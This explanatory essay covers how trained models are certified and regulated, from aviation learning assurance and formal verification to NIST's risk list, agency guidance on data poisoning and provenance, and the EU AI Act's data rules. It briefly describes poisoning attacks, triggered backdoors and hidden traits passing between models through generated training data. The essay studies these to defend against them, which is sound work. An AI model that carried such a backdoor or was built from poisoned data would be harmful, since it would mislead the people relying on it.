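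### Why these steps reveal little about a trained model

The first difficulty is writing detailed requirements. "Find the runway" is a reasonable high-level requirement, but nobody can write the detailed requirements below it, which would have to explain how to recognise a runway from millions of pixel values. Tracing also fails because nobody can say which requirement a particular parameter serves.

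A single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all of the network's neurons to some degree, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies numbers and adds them up in loops. Its most common decision is whether a sum is above zero, and one photograph will normally produce some sums above zero and some below. Because that decision has only one condition, covering both outcomes also satisfies MC/DC for it. If someone replaced all the trained parameters with random numbers, the system would no longer find runways, but coverage would still be 100%.

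DO-178C requires developers to check that every value is correct in any data file that changes what a program does. This rule would have been useful for CrowdStrike's channel files. A file of trained parameters could in principle fall under the same rule, but no single parameter has a correct value, because a model with different parameters could detect runways equally well.

### Learning assurance for a runway camera

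In 2021, EASA proposed focusing assurance more on the learning process and on whether the data are correct, complete and representative (Aviation Today, 2021). Under this approach, called learning assurance, developers have to show with adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs.

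Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance turns this into a W, which is two Vs in a row. In the first V, developers set requirements for the model and its data, collect the data, train the model and check the result. In the second, they put the finished model on the aircraft's computer and test it there.

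For the runway camera, the work begins with the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the model has to operate. It might specify paved runways, daylight or dusk, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, and a range of distances and approach angles. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this description is also the framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data.

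The data are complete if they cover all of these conditions, and representative if the conditions occur in realistic proportions. Completeness requires many pictures. Four times of day, five grades of visibility, three states of the runway surface, four styles of marking, three lighting settings and five distances give 3,600 combinations. By the earlier rule of about 300 tests without a failure, showing a failure rate below 1% in each combination would take more than a million pictures.

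Completeness and representativeness also conflict. If one approach in 10,000 is to a snow-covered runway at dusk, a representative set of 10,000 approaches contains about one example. Developers can collect more such cases, report the results for them separately and weight them by their real frequency in the overall score. EASA's two-year research project, MLEAP, looked for practical ways to check both properties. Few others have worked on the problem in machines of this kind. Only five of the 27 studies that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed dealt with whether the data represented the operating conditions.

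Next, the developers have to check the labels, which here mark the corners of the runway in each picture. They have an advantage over the bank because they can use the aircraft's recorded position and the runway's surveyed coordinates to calculate where the corners should appear. This calculation is independent of the labels, so if the two disagree, at least one is wrong. The surveyed coordinates can also be wrong, as they were for the Airbus in Kathmandu.

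The developers then divide the pictures into separate sets for training, choosing between model versions and final testing. Two frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so dividing the pictures at random would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Keeping whole airports out of training gives a better test, for the same reason that Zech and colleagues needed X-rays from Indiana.

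After training, the developers measure performance on the test set and have to state a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data. One simple limit comes from statistics. If a model is right on a share *Ê* of *m* independent test cases, then with 95% confidence its true accuracy *E* satisfies

*E* ≥ *Ê* − √(3 / 2*m*)

If a model is 99.5% accurate on 10,000 test cases, its true accuracy is at least about 98.3%. As with any test set, the cases must resemble future use, and frames from a single landing are too alike to count as independent. The developers also have to show that small disturbances to the model's input, such as image noise, do not disrupt its output.

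The second V begins when the developers move the model to the aircraft. A small onboard computer may store each parameter with fewer digits than the machines used for training, which slightly changes the outputs. The developers have to show that the move did not make the model worse and have a record that traces the exact model on board back to the raw data.

Outside its operational design domain, the camera should switch itself off or warn the pilot. It can't rely on the model to detect this, because neural networks can produce high-confidence outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

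All of this depends on whether the engineers thought of the conditions that matter. If every runway in the data has a taxiway beside it, the model could learn to look for the pair, and the data would still count as complete under a description that lists only weather, light and markings. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for tracing code to requirements. The domain is a weak substitute because it can show that a picture was of a permitted kind but not why the model gave its answer.

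### Where the rules stood in late 2026

None of this was binding yet. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. Its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI would put requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation rules. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for public comments. On June 3, 2026, the agency released a draft third version of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and highly automated systems that may have no human present. Comments closed on August 12 (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals.

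A joint committee formed in 2019 is writing a technical standard that would do for trained models what DO-178C does for code. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's symposium in April 2026 included a panel called "The first AI Standard is on its Way" (EUROCAE, 2026). Its annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, lists ED-324 among the standards under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

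The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they fly, and it excludes levels A and B. Our camera could therefore help a pilot who can also see the runway, but it could not land the aircraft alone. The first edition also excludes information security, so a developer worried about poisoned training data would need other guidance.

The FAA works from individual projects instead of writing general guidance first. An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence the company had to supply for level D, which covers software whose failure has only minor effects. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. Its developers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, but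 the developers of a runway camera have no such algorithm.

### AMLAS and a statistical model of the operating conditions

Researchers at the University of York published another method in 2021, the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS. It helps developers build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The committee writing ED-324 drew on AMLAS.

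The argument begins with a danger, such as guidance that leads a pilot to land on a taxiway. From this, the developers work out how accurately the model must locate the runway's corners, then what data it needs. AMLAS requires them to justify the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They then argue that the training was suitable, test the model on data withheld from the people who built it, and show that it works in the complete system.

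Much of this matches EASA's process. The main difference is that the developers have to write down why each piece of evidence supports the claim, so a critic can attack a weak step. A reviewer might ask why the team believes that its 40 airports resemble the rest, and discover the taxiway problem. But people who want a project to succeed can write a convincing argument for a dangerous system. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that the aircraft was safe. Zhou also notes that most work of this kind addresses models that classify or perceive things, and offers little help with chatbots.

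Wiesbrock addresses the narrower problem of specifying the mix of operating conditions precisely enough to test against. His method starts with a structured list of everything that can occur, such as weather, light and signals along a railway, and adds how often each occurs. Engineers also describe how the conditions depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. The engineers divide the conditions into finer categories until they are willing to assume the system performs about equally well throughout each one. The resulting model of operating conditions then provides representative test cases and a rule for when to stop testing.

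The dependencies can matter a great deal. Suppose that 20% of approaches are at night, 10% are in haze, and our camera misses the runway at the rates shown here:

| Condition | Miss rate | Share if haze is equally common day and night | Share if haze is mostly at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.1% | 72% | 76% |
| Clear night | 1% | 18% | 14% |
| Hazy day | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Hazy night | 10% | 2% | 6% |
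| All approaches | | **0.61% missed** | **0.90% missed** |

Night and haze each have the same overall frequency in both columns, but the camera misses almost 50% more runways in the second. A developer who knew only how often each condition occurs could not tell which figure was right.

This defines a representative test precisely enough for a second team to reproduce it. Someone still has to estimate the frequencies, and a wrong estimate would distort every result that depends on it. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling for automatic trains, which keep to a track, whereas aircraft operate in a less orderly environment.

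### What a proof can and cannot establish

Developers of conventional code can sometimes get stronger evidence than tests provide by using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers use proofs in place of some tests, but proofs have historically taken a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

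Language models can now write some of these proofs, which should lower the cost. Faults in a model's training data do not carry over into the proofs, because a conventional program checks every step and rejects any proof that is wrong. The remaining risk is that the model or its users state the wrong property. For example, a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its results are correct.

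Engineers can prove things about neural networks too, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Suppose a tiny one estimates how many metres the aircraft is to the side of the runway from the brightness of two parts of the picture, *a* and *b*:

*y* = 3 × max(0, 2*a* − *b*) + 1

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the estimate is 3.4 metres. The developers want to prove that it changes by no more than half a metre if each brightness changes by up to 0.05. Then *a* lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and *b* between 0.35 and 0.45, so 2*a* − *b* lies between 0.65 and 0.95, and *y* lies between 2.95 and 3.85. The largest change is 0.45 metres, which proves the property for infinitely many pictures. If each brightness can change by 0.1, the property is false, because *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3 raise the estimate to 4.3 metres.

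In large networks, simple ranges like these quickly become too wide to be useful. For example, if two neurons always produce the same number and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a method that tracks each neuron's range separately will allow other values. Exact methods avoid this, but their computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

Another obstacle is stating the properties to check. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so the researchers could state useful properties, for example that the network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

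The important property for the runway camera is that its model finds the runway in every picture that contains one. To prove this, the developers would need a mathematical definition of all such pictures, and they trained a model because they had none. The training data do not provide that definition, because the labels on a thousand photographs do not specify what counts as a runway in a new one.

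Developers can still take a labelled photograph and prove that the model gives the same answer for every picture that differs from it only slightly. This rules out some failures caused by noise. But if someone labelled a taxiway as a runway and the model learned the mistake, the proof would show that the model repeats the mistake for every similar picture.

### Does conventional certification measure reliability?

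A defender of trained models can object that regulators approve conventional software without anyone measuring how often it fails. DO-178C sets out activities and records, but it doesn't assign a failure rate to a program, even at level A. If regulators accept a good development process as evidence for code, they could accept a good data process as evidence for a model.

The main support for this objection came from a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The table shows the usual safety targets for large aircraft and roughly how many hours of failure-free testing would demonstrate each with 95% confidence. The targets apply to a whole system, of which software is only a part.

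| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target failure rate per flight hour | Failure-free test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered running several versions of a program side by side. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, they will almost never fail together. But showing that the failures are unrelated would take impractically long tests, and separate teams often make the same mistakes. Two runway models trained on the same photographs would be even less independent.

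The objection is right that nobody has measured the reliability of level A software, but that doesn't make the two kinds of process evidence equally strong. A reviewer of conventional code can compare a line with the requirement it serves, and can sometimes prove the line is right, whereas a reviewer of training data examines the material the model was made from and has to infer from tests how the model will behave. Conventional airborne software also has decades of service behind it, though that record doesn't show which parts of DO-178C helped.

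The FAA has a related concern that ED-324 focuses on the development process and not enough on the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants requirements for measurable characteristics of each model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how fully the data cover the permitted inputs.

That kind of measurement is practical at level D and perhaps, with recorded flights and simulation, at level C. EASA and the committee writing ED-324 also go no further than level C, though EASA's reasons are a lack of experience and of accepted methods. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker from Collins Aerospace argues for judging a function by its behaviour, since "the pilot doesn't care whether it's a neural network or conventional software". That approach works for a system that suggests a cruising altitude. At level A, no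 practical test can measure the behaviour well enough, so regulators have to rely on what they can learn from the program itself.

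## NIST's list of how AI risks differ from software risks

An appendix to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists fourteen risks that are "new or increased" compared with traditional software. Congress told NIST, the US standards institute, to write the framework. It is meant for organizations of every kind, and using it is voluntary.

### Five risks from data

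In the first entry, NIST says that the training data may not be a "true or appropriate representation" of the intended use, and that the ground truth, meaning the right answers, may not exist or be available. The X-ray networks had the first problem, since images from two hospitals did not represent a third. The sepsis model had the second, since three official definitions gave three sets of right answers. NIST doesn't suggest how to judge whether data are representative enough, and it claims only that these problems "may" occur, so no evidence could refute either claim.

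Another entry is the "dependency and reliance on data for training tasks", together with the greater volume and complexity of the data. This entry is the most relevant to whether training data make AI more vulnerable, but it is also the vaguest, because it describes a feature of AI systems without explaining what goes wrong. A large volume of data is dangerous mainly because nobody can read it all, and it can even help, as when thousands of correctly labelled transfers outweigh a clerk's one mistake.

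NIST also warns that intentional or unintentional changes during training "may fundamentally alter AI system performance". Such changes include poisoning attacks and new random seeds. But changing one line of code can do the same to a conventional program. If AI is different, it must be because a smaller change is enough or because the change is harder to see, and NIST mentions neither. Later experiments addressed the first possibility, showing that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to alter a model's behavior.

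The fourth data risk is that datasets become outdated or detached from their original context. Some COVID-19 researchers, for example, used X-rays of children as their healthy comparison group. Conventional software has the same weakness, as with the Russian rocket set up for a different launch site, so AI at most increases this risk.

The fifth is that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance because of "data, model, or concept drift". The appendix doesn't define these terms. Engineers usually say that data drift is a change in the inputs *x*, and concept drift is a change in the right answer *y* for a given input:

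data drift: P(*x*) changes

concept drift: P(*y* | *x*) changes

Data drift occurs if the bank's customers start sending larger sums. If thieves learn that the bank flags transfers above 10,000 and start stealing 9,000 at a time, the result is concept drift, because a transfer of 9,000 is now more likely to be fraud. A check on the distribution of amounts could easily miss this change if the thefts are a small share of all transfers.

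This is the easiest of the five claims to test, since someone could count how often companies retrain models and update programs. NIST doesn't give a count. The result isn't obvious, because some conventional software also needs constant updates. For example, CrowdStrike sends out new detection patterns whenever attackers change their methods.

### Three risks from testing

NIST considers testing standards for AI underdeveloped, and says developers can't document their work to the standard expected of traditional software "for all but the simplest of cases". The claim about documentation is one of the boldest on the list and one of the few that evidence could refute. It is consistent with plans in aviation, where the first planned standard for trained models excludes the two most critical levels of software.

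NIST next claims that testers have difficulty running regular tests or deciding what to test, because AI systems "are not subject to the same controls as traditional code development". The difficulty is real, but the explanation is doubtful, because organizations could apply the traditional controls to AI. As in aviation, those controls would reveal little about a trained model. The lack of a detailed specification explains the difficulty better.

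NIST's last entry is an inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures". The model that learned from insecure code and then recommended violence is a good example, because researchers discovered the change only by sampling its answers. But the entry is too broad if taken literally, since Katz and colleagues had already proved some properties of small collision-avoidance networks for every permitted input.

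The other six entries cover the scale of AI systems, the use of pretrained models, unpredictable failures, privacy, opacity and the cost of computing. The list's only indication of size is that many systems have "billions or even trillions of decision points". NIST doesn't explain what a decision point is. If it means a parameter, the figure is about right, but a parameter is not a decision in the way a branch in conventional code is. The figure therefore can't be compared with any count for ordinary software.

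### A list without measurements

The appendix cites no studies and gives no failure rates or other measurements. It doesn't define traditional software, so it is unclear whether the comparison includes programs that take much of their behaviour from data files. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on how to measure AI risks, and it leaves it to future research to determine whether the framework works.

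The list is meant to help managers decide what to look for, and it can still do that. It can't show how much more vulnerable AI is than conventional software. Researchers at UC Berkeley endorsed a draft of the appendix, and later guidance from security agencies and a European standards body cites the framework, but this agreement adds little evidence because it provides no measurements of the difference.

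NIST has to formally review the framework by 2028. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page confirms that a revision is under way, but NIST had not published it by early December 2026. The agency has added a supplement on generative AI and begun one on critical infrastructure. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST could remove these references without changing the framework's main claims about data and testing.

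### How security agencies turned the risk into advice

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). They reason that because models "learn their decision logic from data", an attacker who can change the data can change the logic. It is mainly for organizations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of power grids or other critical infrastructure.

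The agencies advise using authoritative sources where possible and recording each item's origin. The record should be a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter. If someone permanently crops a picture, for example, the new version gets its own entry. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

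The agencies also suggest that buyers demand a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". A supplier could honestly sign one for a dataset with 250 poisoned documents if nobody had noticed them.

### How hashing and signing work

A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing the file should change the hash. For the bank's eight labelled transfers, a toy hash could add up the amounts labelled as fraud and take the remainder after dividing by 33. With the correct labels, the sum is 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 = 60 and the hash is 27. If someone relabels the transfer of 8 as fraud, the sum is 68 and the hash is 2.

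An attacker who can change the file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature prevents this with two keys: a private key that only the signer knows, and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the clerk's private key is 7 and the public key is 3. The clerk raises the hash to the power 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, written "mod 33":

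signature = 27⁷ mod 33 = 3

Anyone can then check the signature by raising it to the power 3:

3³ mod 33 = 27

This equals the file's hash, so the check passes. If an attacker later relabels the 8, the file's hash becomes 2, which doesn't match 27. The attacker can't make a valid new signature without the private key.

Now suppose the clerk mislabels the 8 before signing. The hash is 2, the signature is 2⁷ mod 33 = 29, and the check gives 29³ mod 33 = 2, which matches the hash. The check passes even though the label is wrong, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the transfer was fraudulent.

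Real hash functions take every part of the file into account, and the numbers in real keys are hundreds of digits long. With a number as small as 33, anyone could work out the private key. The agencies recommend newer kinds of signature that should also withstand quantum computers, but these have the same blind spot:

| What goes wrong | Hash stored beside the file | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| A download error corrupts the file | Detects it | Detects it |
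| An attacker changes a label but not the hash | Detects it | Detects it |
| An attacker changes a label and replaces the hash | Misses it | Detects it |
| An attacker with a stolen key signs a changed file | Misses it | Misses it |
| The clerk signs a file with a wrong label | Misses it | Misses it |

A provenance record wouldn't reveal the clerk's mistake either, but once the bank discovered it, the record would let the bank look up every label the clerk had entered and every model trained on those labels. The agencies acknowledge the same limit in content credentials, which are signed records of who made and edited a picture or other media. These credentials can help show that a picture is authentic, but they don't establish that what it shows is true.

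### Web pages without a trusted original

The agencies recommend checking each item in a dataset of web addresses against a published hash, although this can exclude many harmless pictures. For Wikipedia, they suggest copying articles in a random order or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them. Both of the Wikipedia measures give volunteers more time to find a malicious edit, but the volunteers still have to recognize it.

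General web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to hash, and legitimate pages change all the time. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by keeping a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. This makes an attack harder, but it also discards anything that appears only once. An attacker who runs many websites, as the Pravda network does, could still meet the requirement.

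The agencies call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and advise organizations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly. Few organizations could follow that advice and still train their own large language model, since most of the training text comes from web crawls.

### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that those examples no longer affect the model. This can correct a stray wrong label, but Souly and colleagues' results later in 2025 suggest that it is a poor defence against backdoors.

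The agencies also offer a rule for distinguishing drift from an attack: slow, gradual changes in a model's behaviour are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. The rule may help investigators decide what to check first, but it can't establish the cause. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a data supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the inputs overnight. The sudden rise in sepsis alerts in 2020 wasn't caused by an attacker either. A backdoor, on the other hand, is an attack that causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

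NIST has developed a common vocabulary for these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by features such as the stage at which the attacker acts and what the attacker knows. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on AI agents. The draft covers methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, a more modest aim than preventing them.

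### The European standard

ETSI, a European standards body, warns in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after developers apply controls. This presumably means higher than in conventional software, but ETSI, like NIST, gives no figure.

ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. In it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organization has to meet the requirements only if it wants to claim to follow the standard, or if a contract or law requires it.

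Developers "shall" publish hashes of any model components they share, so that users can check that the components are genuine. They "shall" also document where they got public training data and how they used it. ETSI requires this documentation because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The record "should" include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

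Suppose a security company reports that criminals took over a website on March 1 and filled it with poisoned text. A developer who recorded the address and collection time of each page can search for pages collected from that site since then. But those records don't show what a page contained, and the criminals may have changed it again, so the developer also needs a saved copy, ideally with a hash to show that nobody has altered it. The developer can't learn of an unreported attack from the records of addresses and times.

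### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their suppliers and versions. After the discovery of the XZ backdoor, a company with such lists could search them for XZ versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 instead of examining every program separately. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets and other models used to build a model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, added support for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024, respectively.

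For the bank's fraud model, the list might look like this:

| Component | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | Name and version | Does the program have a known security flaw? |
| Transfers | Payments export for March, with its hash | Did the model learn from the amounts that were 10% too low? |
| Labels | Clerk's name and dates | Which models learned from this clerk's mistakes? |
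| Starting model | None | Could the model have inherited a backdoor? |

For a language model, the list should also name any model that generated training data, because hidden traits can pass from one model to another through that data. The agencies similarly advise tracking the data used to train each model in a series of models derived from one another.

An AI bill of materials is useful only if it is detailed enough. A developer can't tell from an entry such as "Common Crawl, March 2026" whether the training set includes a particular poisoned page.

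It is hard to tell how widely developers use these lists. ETSI requires developers to keep an inventory of their assets, which could serve much the same purpose. ETSI also refers to US guidance on software bills of materials, but doesn't require a bill of materials for training data. Companies that sell leading models generally don't publish detailed lists of their training data, so outsiders can't see what records they keep. A customer who builds on one of these models can list its name and version, but usually not the data it was trained on.

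## The EU AI Act's rules on training data

NIST's list of AI risks is voluntary guidance, but the European Union (EU) has written some of the same concerns into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to meet rules on data quality. A provider is an organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A provider can break these rules before its system has harmed anyone.

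High-risk systems include AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The bank's fraud model would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

### What Article 10 requires

The main rules on data are in Article 10, which applies to training data, test data and the validation data that developers use to compare versions of a model. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text. Providers must manage the design choices behind the data, the data's origin, and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must state what they assume the data measure, and assess whether they have enough suitable data. They must also look for biases that could endanger people, harm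 their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. They must identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to deal with them.

The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, confirms that these requirements cover the labels. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, so a provider could not ignore the differences between hospitals that misled the X-ray networks.

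The Act lets a provider meet the quality criteria with a combination of data sets, even if no single set would meet them alone. This is sensible when one set fills a gap in another, but it could also cause problems. The COVID-19 detectors learned their shortcuts because their training data combined separate collections, and checking the combined totals for age, sex and disease would not reveal such a shortcut.

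Article 10 also treats learned and hand-written systems differently. The Act's definition of AI can include expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote. If a high-risk system involves no training, the article applies only to its test data.

### How lawmakers softened the 2021 proposal

The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without limiting this to what was feasible. Critics called the requirement unachievable, and the evidence supports them. Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels in all ten popular test sets they examined. Completeness is just as hard to achieve, since even a short list of weather, light and runway conditions produced 3,600 combinations for the runway camera.

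The law firm Taylor Wessing also objected in 2021 that the Commission had not explained when data count as representative, so companies could not know whether they complied. Yet the proposed fines for breaching Article 10 went up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, which was higher than under the EU's data protection law and the same as for AI practices that the proposal banned.

A later draft, quoted by the law firm Baker Botts, required data that were "appropriately vetted for errors", which a regulator could check by looking at what the provider had done. The final wording is vaguer, because a provider can nearly always find a few more errors by spending more money, and Article 10 doesn't specify how much effort is enough.

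### Accuracy, poisoning and fines

*Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. If the system continues to learn while in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that it later trains on its own biased outputs.

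The article specifically mentions data poisoning and requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pre-trained components. The measures don't have to succeed every time, so a provider that missed 250 poisoned documents would not automatically have broken the law, but it would have to show that its precautions were reasonable.

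The final Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of these duties. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a small company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000.

### The new dates and the missing standards

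These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. Days before that, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI in aircraft, and now in machinery, falls under those sectors' own rules instead.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on corrected data counts as such a change. If it does, a provider could lose the exemption by correcting its data, which would give it a reason to leave errors in place.

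The EU gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Act sets goals, and harmonised standards explain how to meet them. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, has been in force since October 14, 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

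The standards most relevant to Article 10 are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg, listed the drafts on data sets, bias and cybersecurity as under development in July. Napolitano (2026) writes in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the bias draft opened for public comment in October. She argues that the draft's interpretation of fairness will in effect decide what compliance means. One possible measure is whether a system selects the same share of each group, and another is whether it misses the same share of suitable people in each. If the groups contain different shares of suitable people, a system that makes no errors can't satisfy both.

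The draft standard on data sets is more detailed than the Act. Davenport (2025) was leading the group writing the standard when he described the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It had sections on poisoned data, poisoned labels and the "semantic independence" of test data. Semantic independence presumably means more than using different examples for training and testing. If so, the standard might address the problem of the bank clerk who labelled both sets.

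To save time, the standards bodies may skip the final vote on a draft that gets a positive result in its public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. Companies could therefore start with a standard with known, unfixed faults. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how these bodies work.

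Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and that these requirements are still too demanding. The changes to Article 10 support the first point, since they left the data quality criteria unchanged.

### A recruitment filter trained on past hiring

Suppose a company trains a filter on 1,000 past applications, each labelled "hired" or "rejected". Suppose also that one applicant in five was suitable among both men and women, but that managers overlooked half of the suitable women:

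| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Suitable | 160 | 40 |
| Hired | 160 | 20 |

A filter that copies the managers' decisions matches all 1,000 labels, so its measured accuracy is 100%. A filter that picks every suitable applicant differs from the labels on 20 women and scores 98%. Based on these scores, the company would choose the first filter, which selects 20% of the men and 10% of the women.

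The labels in these data all correctly show whom the company hired, but 20 are wrong if they are meant to record who was suitable. Article 10 helps because it requires the provider to write down its assumption that "hired" means "suitable", which a reviewer can then challenge.

The Act would require a good deal of paperwork. Its list of technical documents includes datasheets on where the data came from and how people labelled them, as well as dated and signed test reports. For this filter, the provider might need the following:

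| Subject | What to document | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices | Why the filter predicts hiring and not later performance at work | Whether another label would change who gets through |
| Origin | Years, offices and jobs covered, and why the company collected the CVs | Whether they resemble today's applications |
| Preparation and labelling | Who made each decision and which applications someone removed | Whether a second person, who can't see the outcome, agrees |
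| Assumptions | That "hired" means "suitable" | How many rejected applicants were suitable |
| Bias | Groups at risk and steps taken | Selection and miss rates for each group |
| Gaps | Jobs or groups with few past applicants | Separate results, or a limit on where the company uses the filter |
| Accuracy and robustness | Error rates and known limits | Whether a new layout or a different first name changes the result |

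The second person is the most important safeguard, because the other checks mostly rely on the managers' decisions. Performance reviews can't replace that person, because the company has no reviews of the people it rejected. Deleting the applicants' sex from the data wouldn't be enough either. A model may be able to infer it from career breaks or membership of a women's sports club, much as the X-ray networks could recognize a hospital even without its metal tokens.

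Testing for ethnic bias requires sensitive personal data. The Act allows providers to use such data only if no other data would work, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias. A provider that retrains its filter a year later may have to collect them again. Davenport's group left this permission out of its draft, partly because its members didn't know how to standardize terms such as "strictly necessary".

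If the filter is built on another company's language model, the provider probably can't see that model's training data. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide, but it doesn't give the provider an automatic right to inspect the training data.

The company would assess its own filter and keep the documents for the authorities. No outside body would have to approve the filter, because among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an independent assessment.

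### The Cyber Resilience Act and faults that no patch can fix

The EU regulates the security of conventional products under a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. It covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must design their products to be secure and may not sell them with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. They must also keep a list of software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and normally provide free security updates for at least five years. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability.

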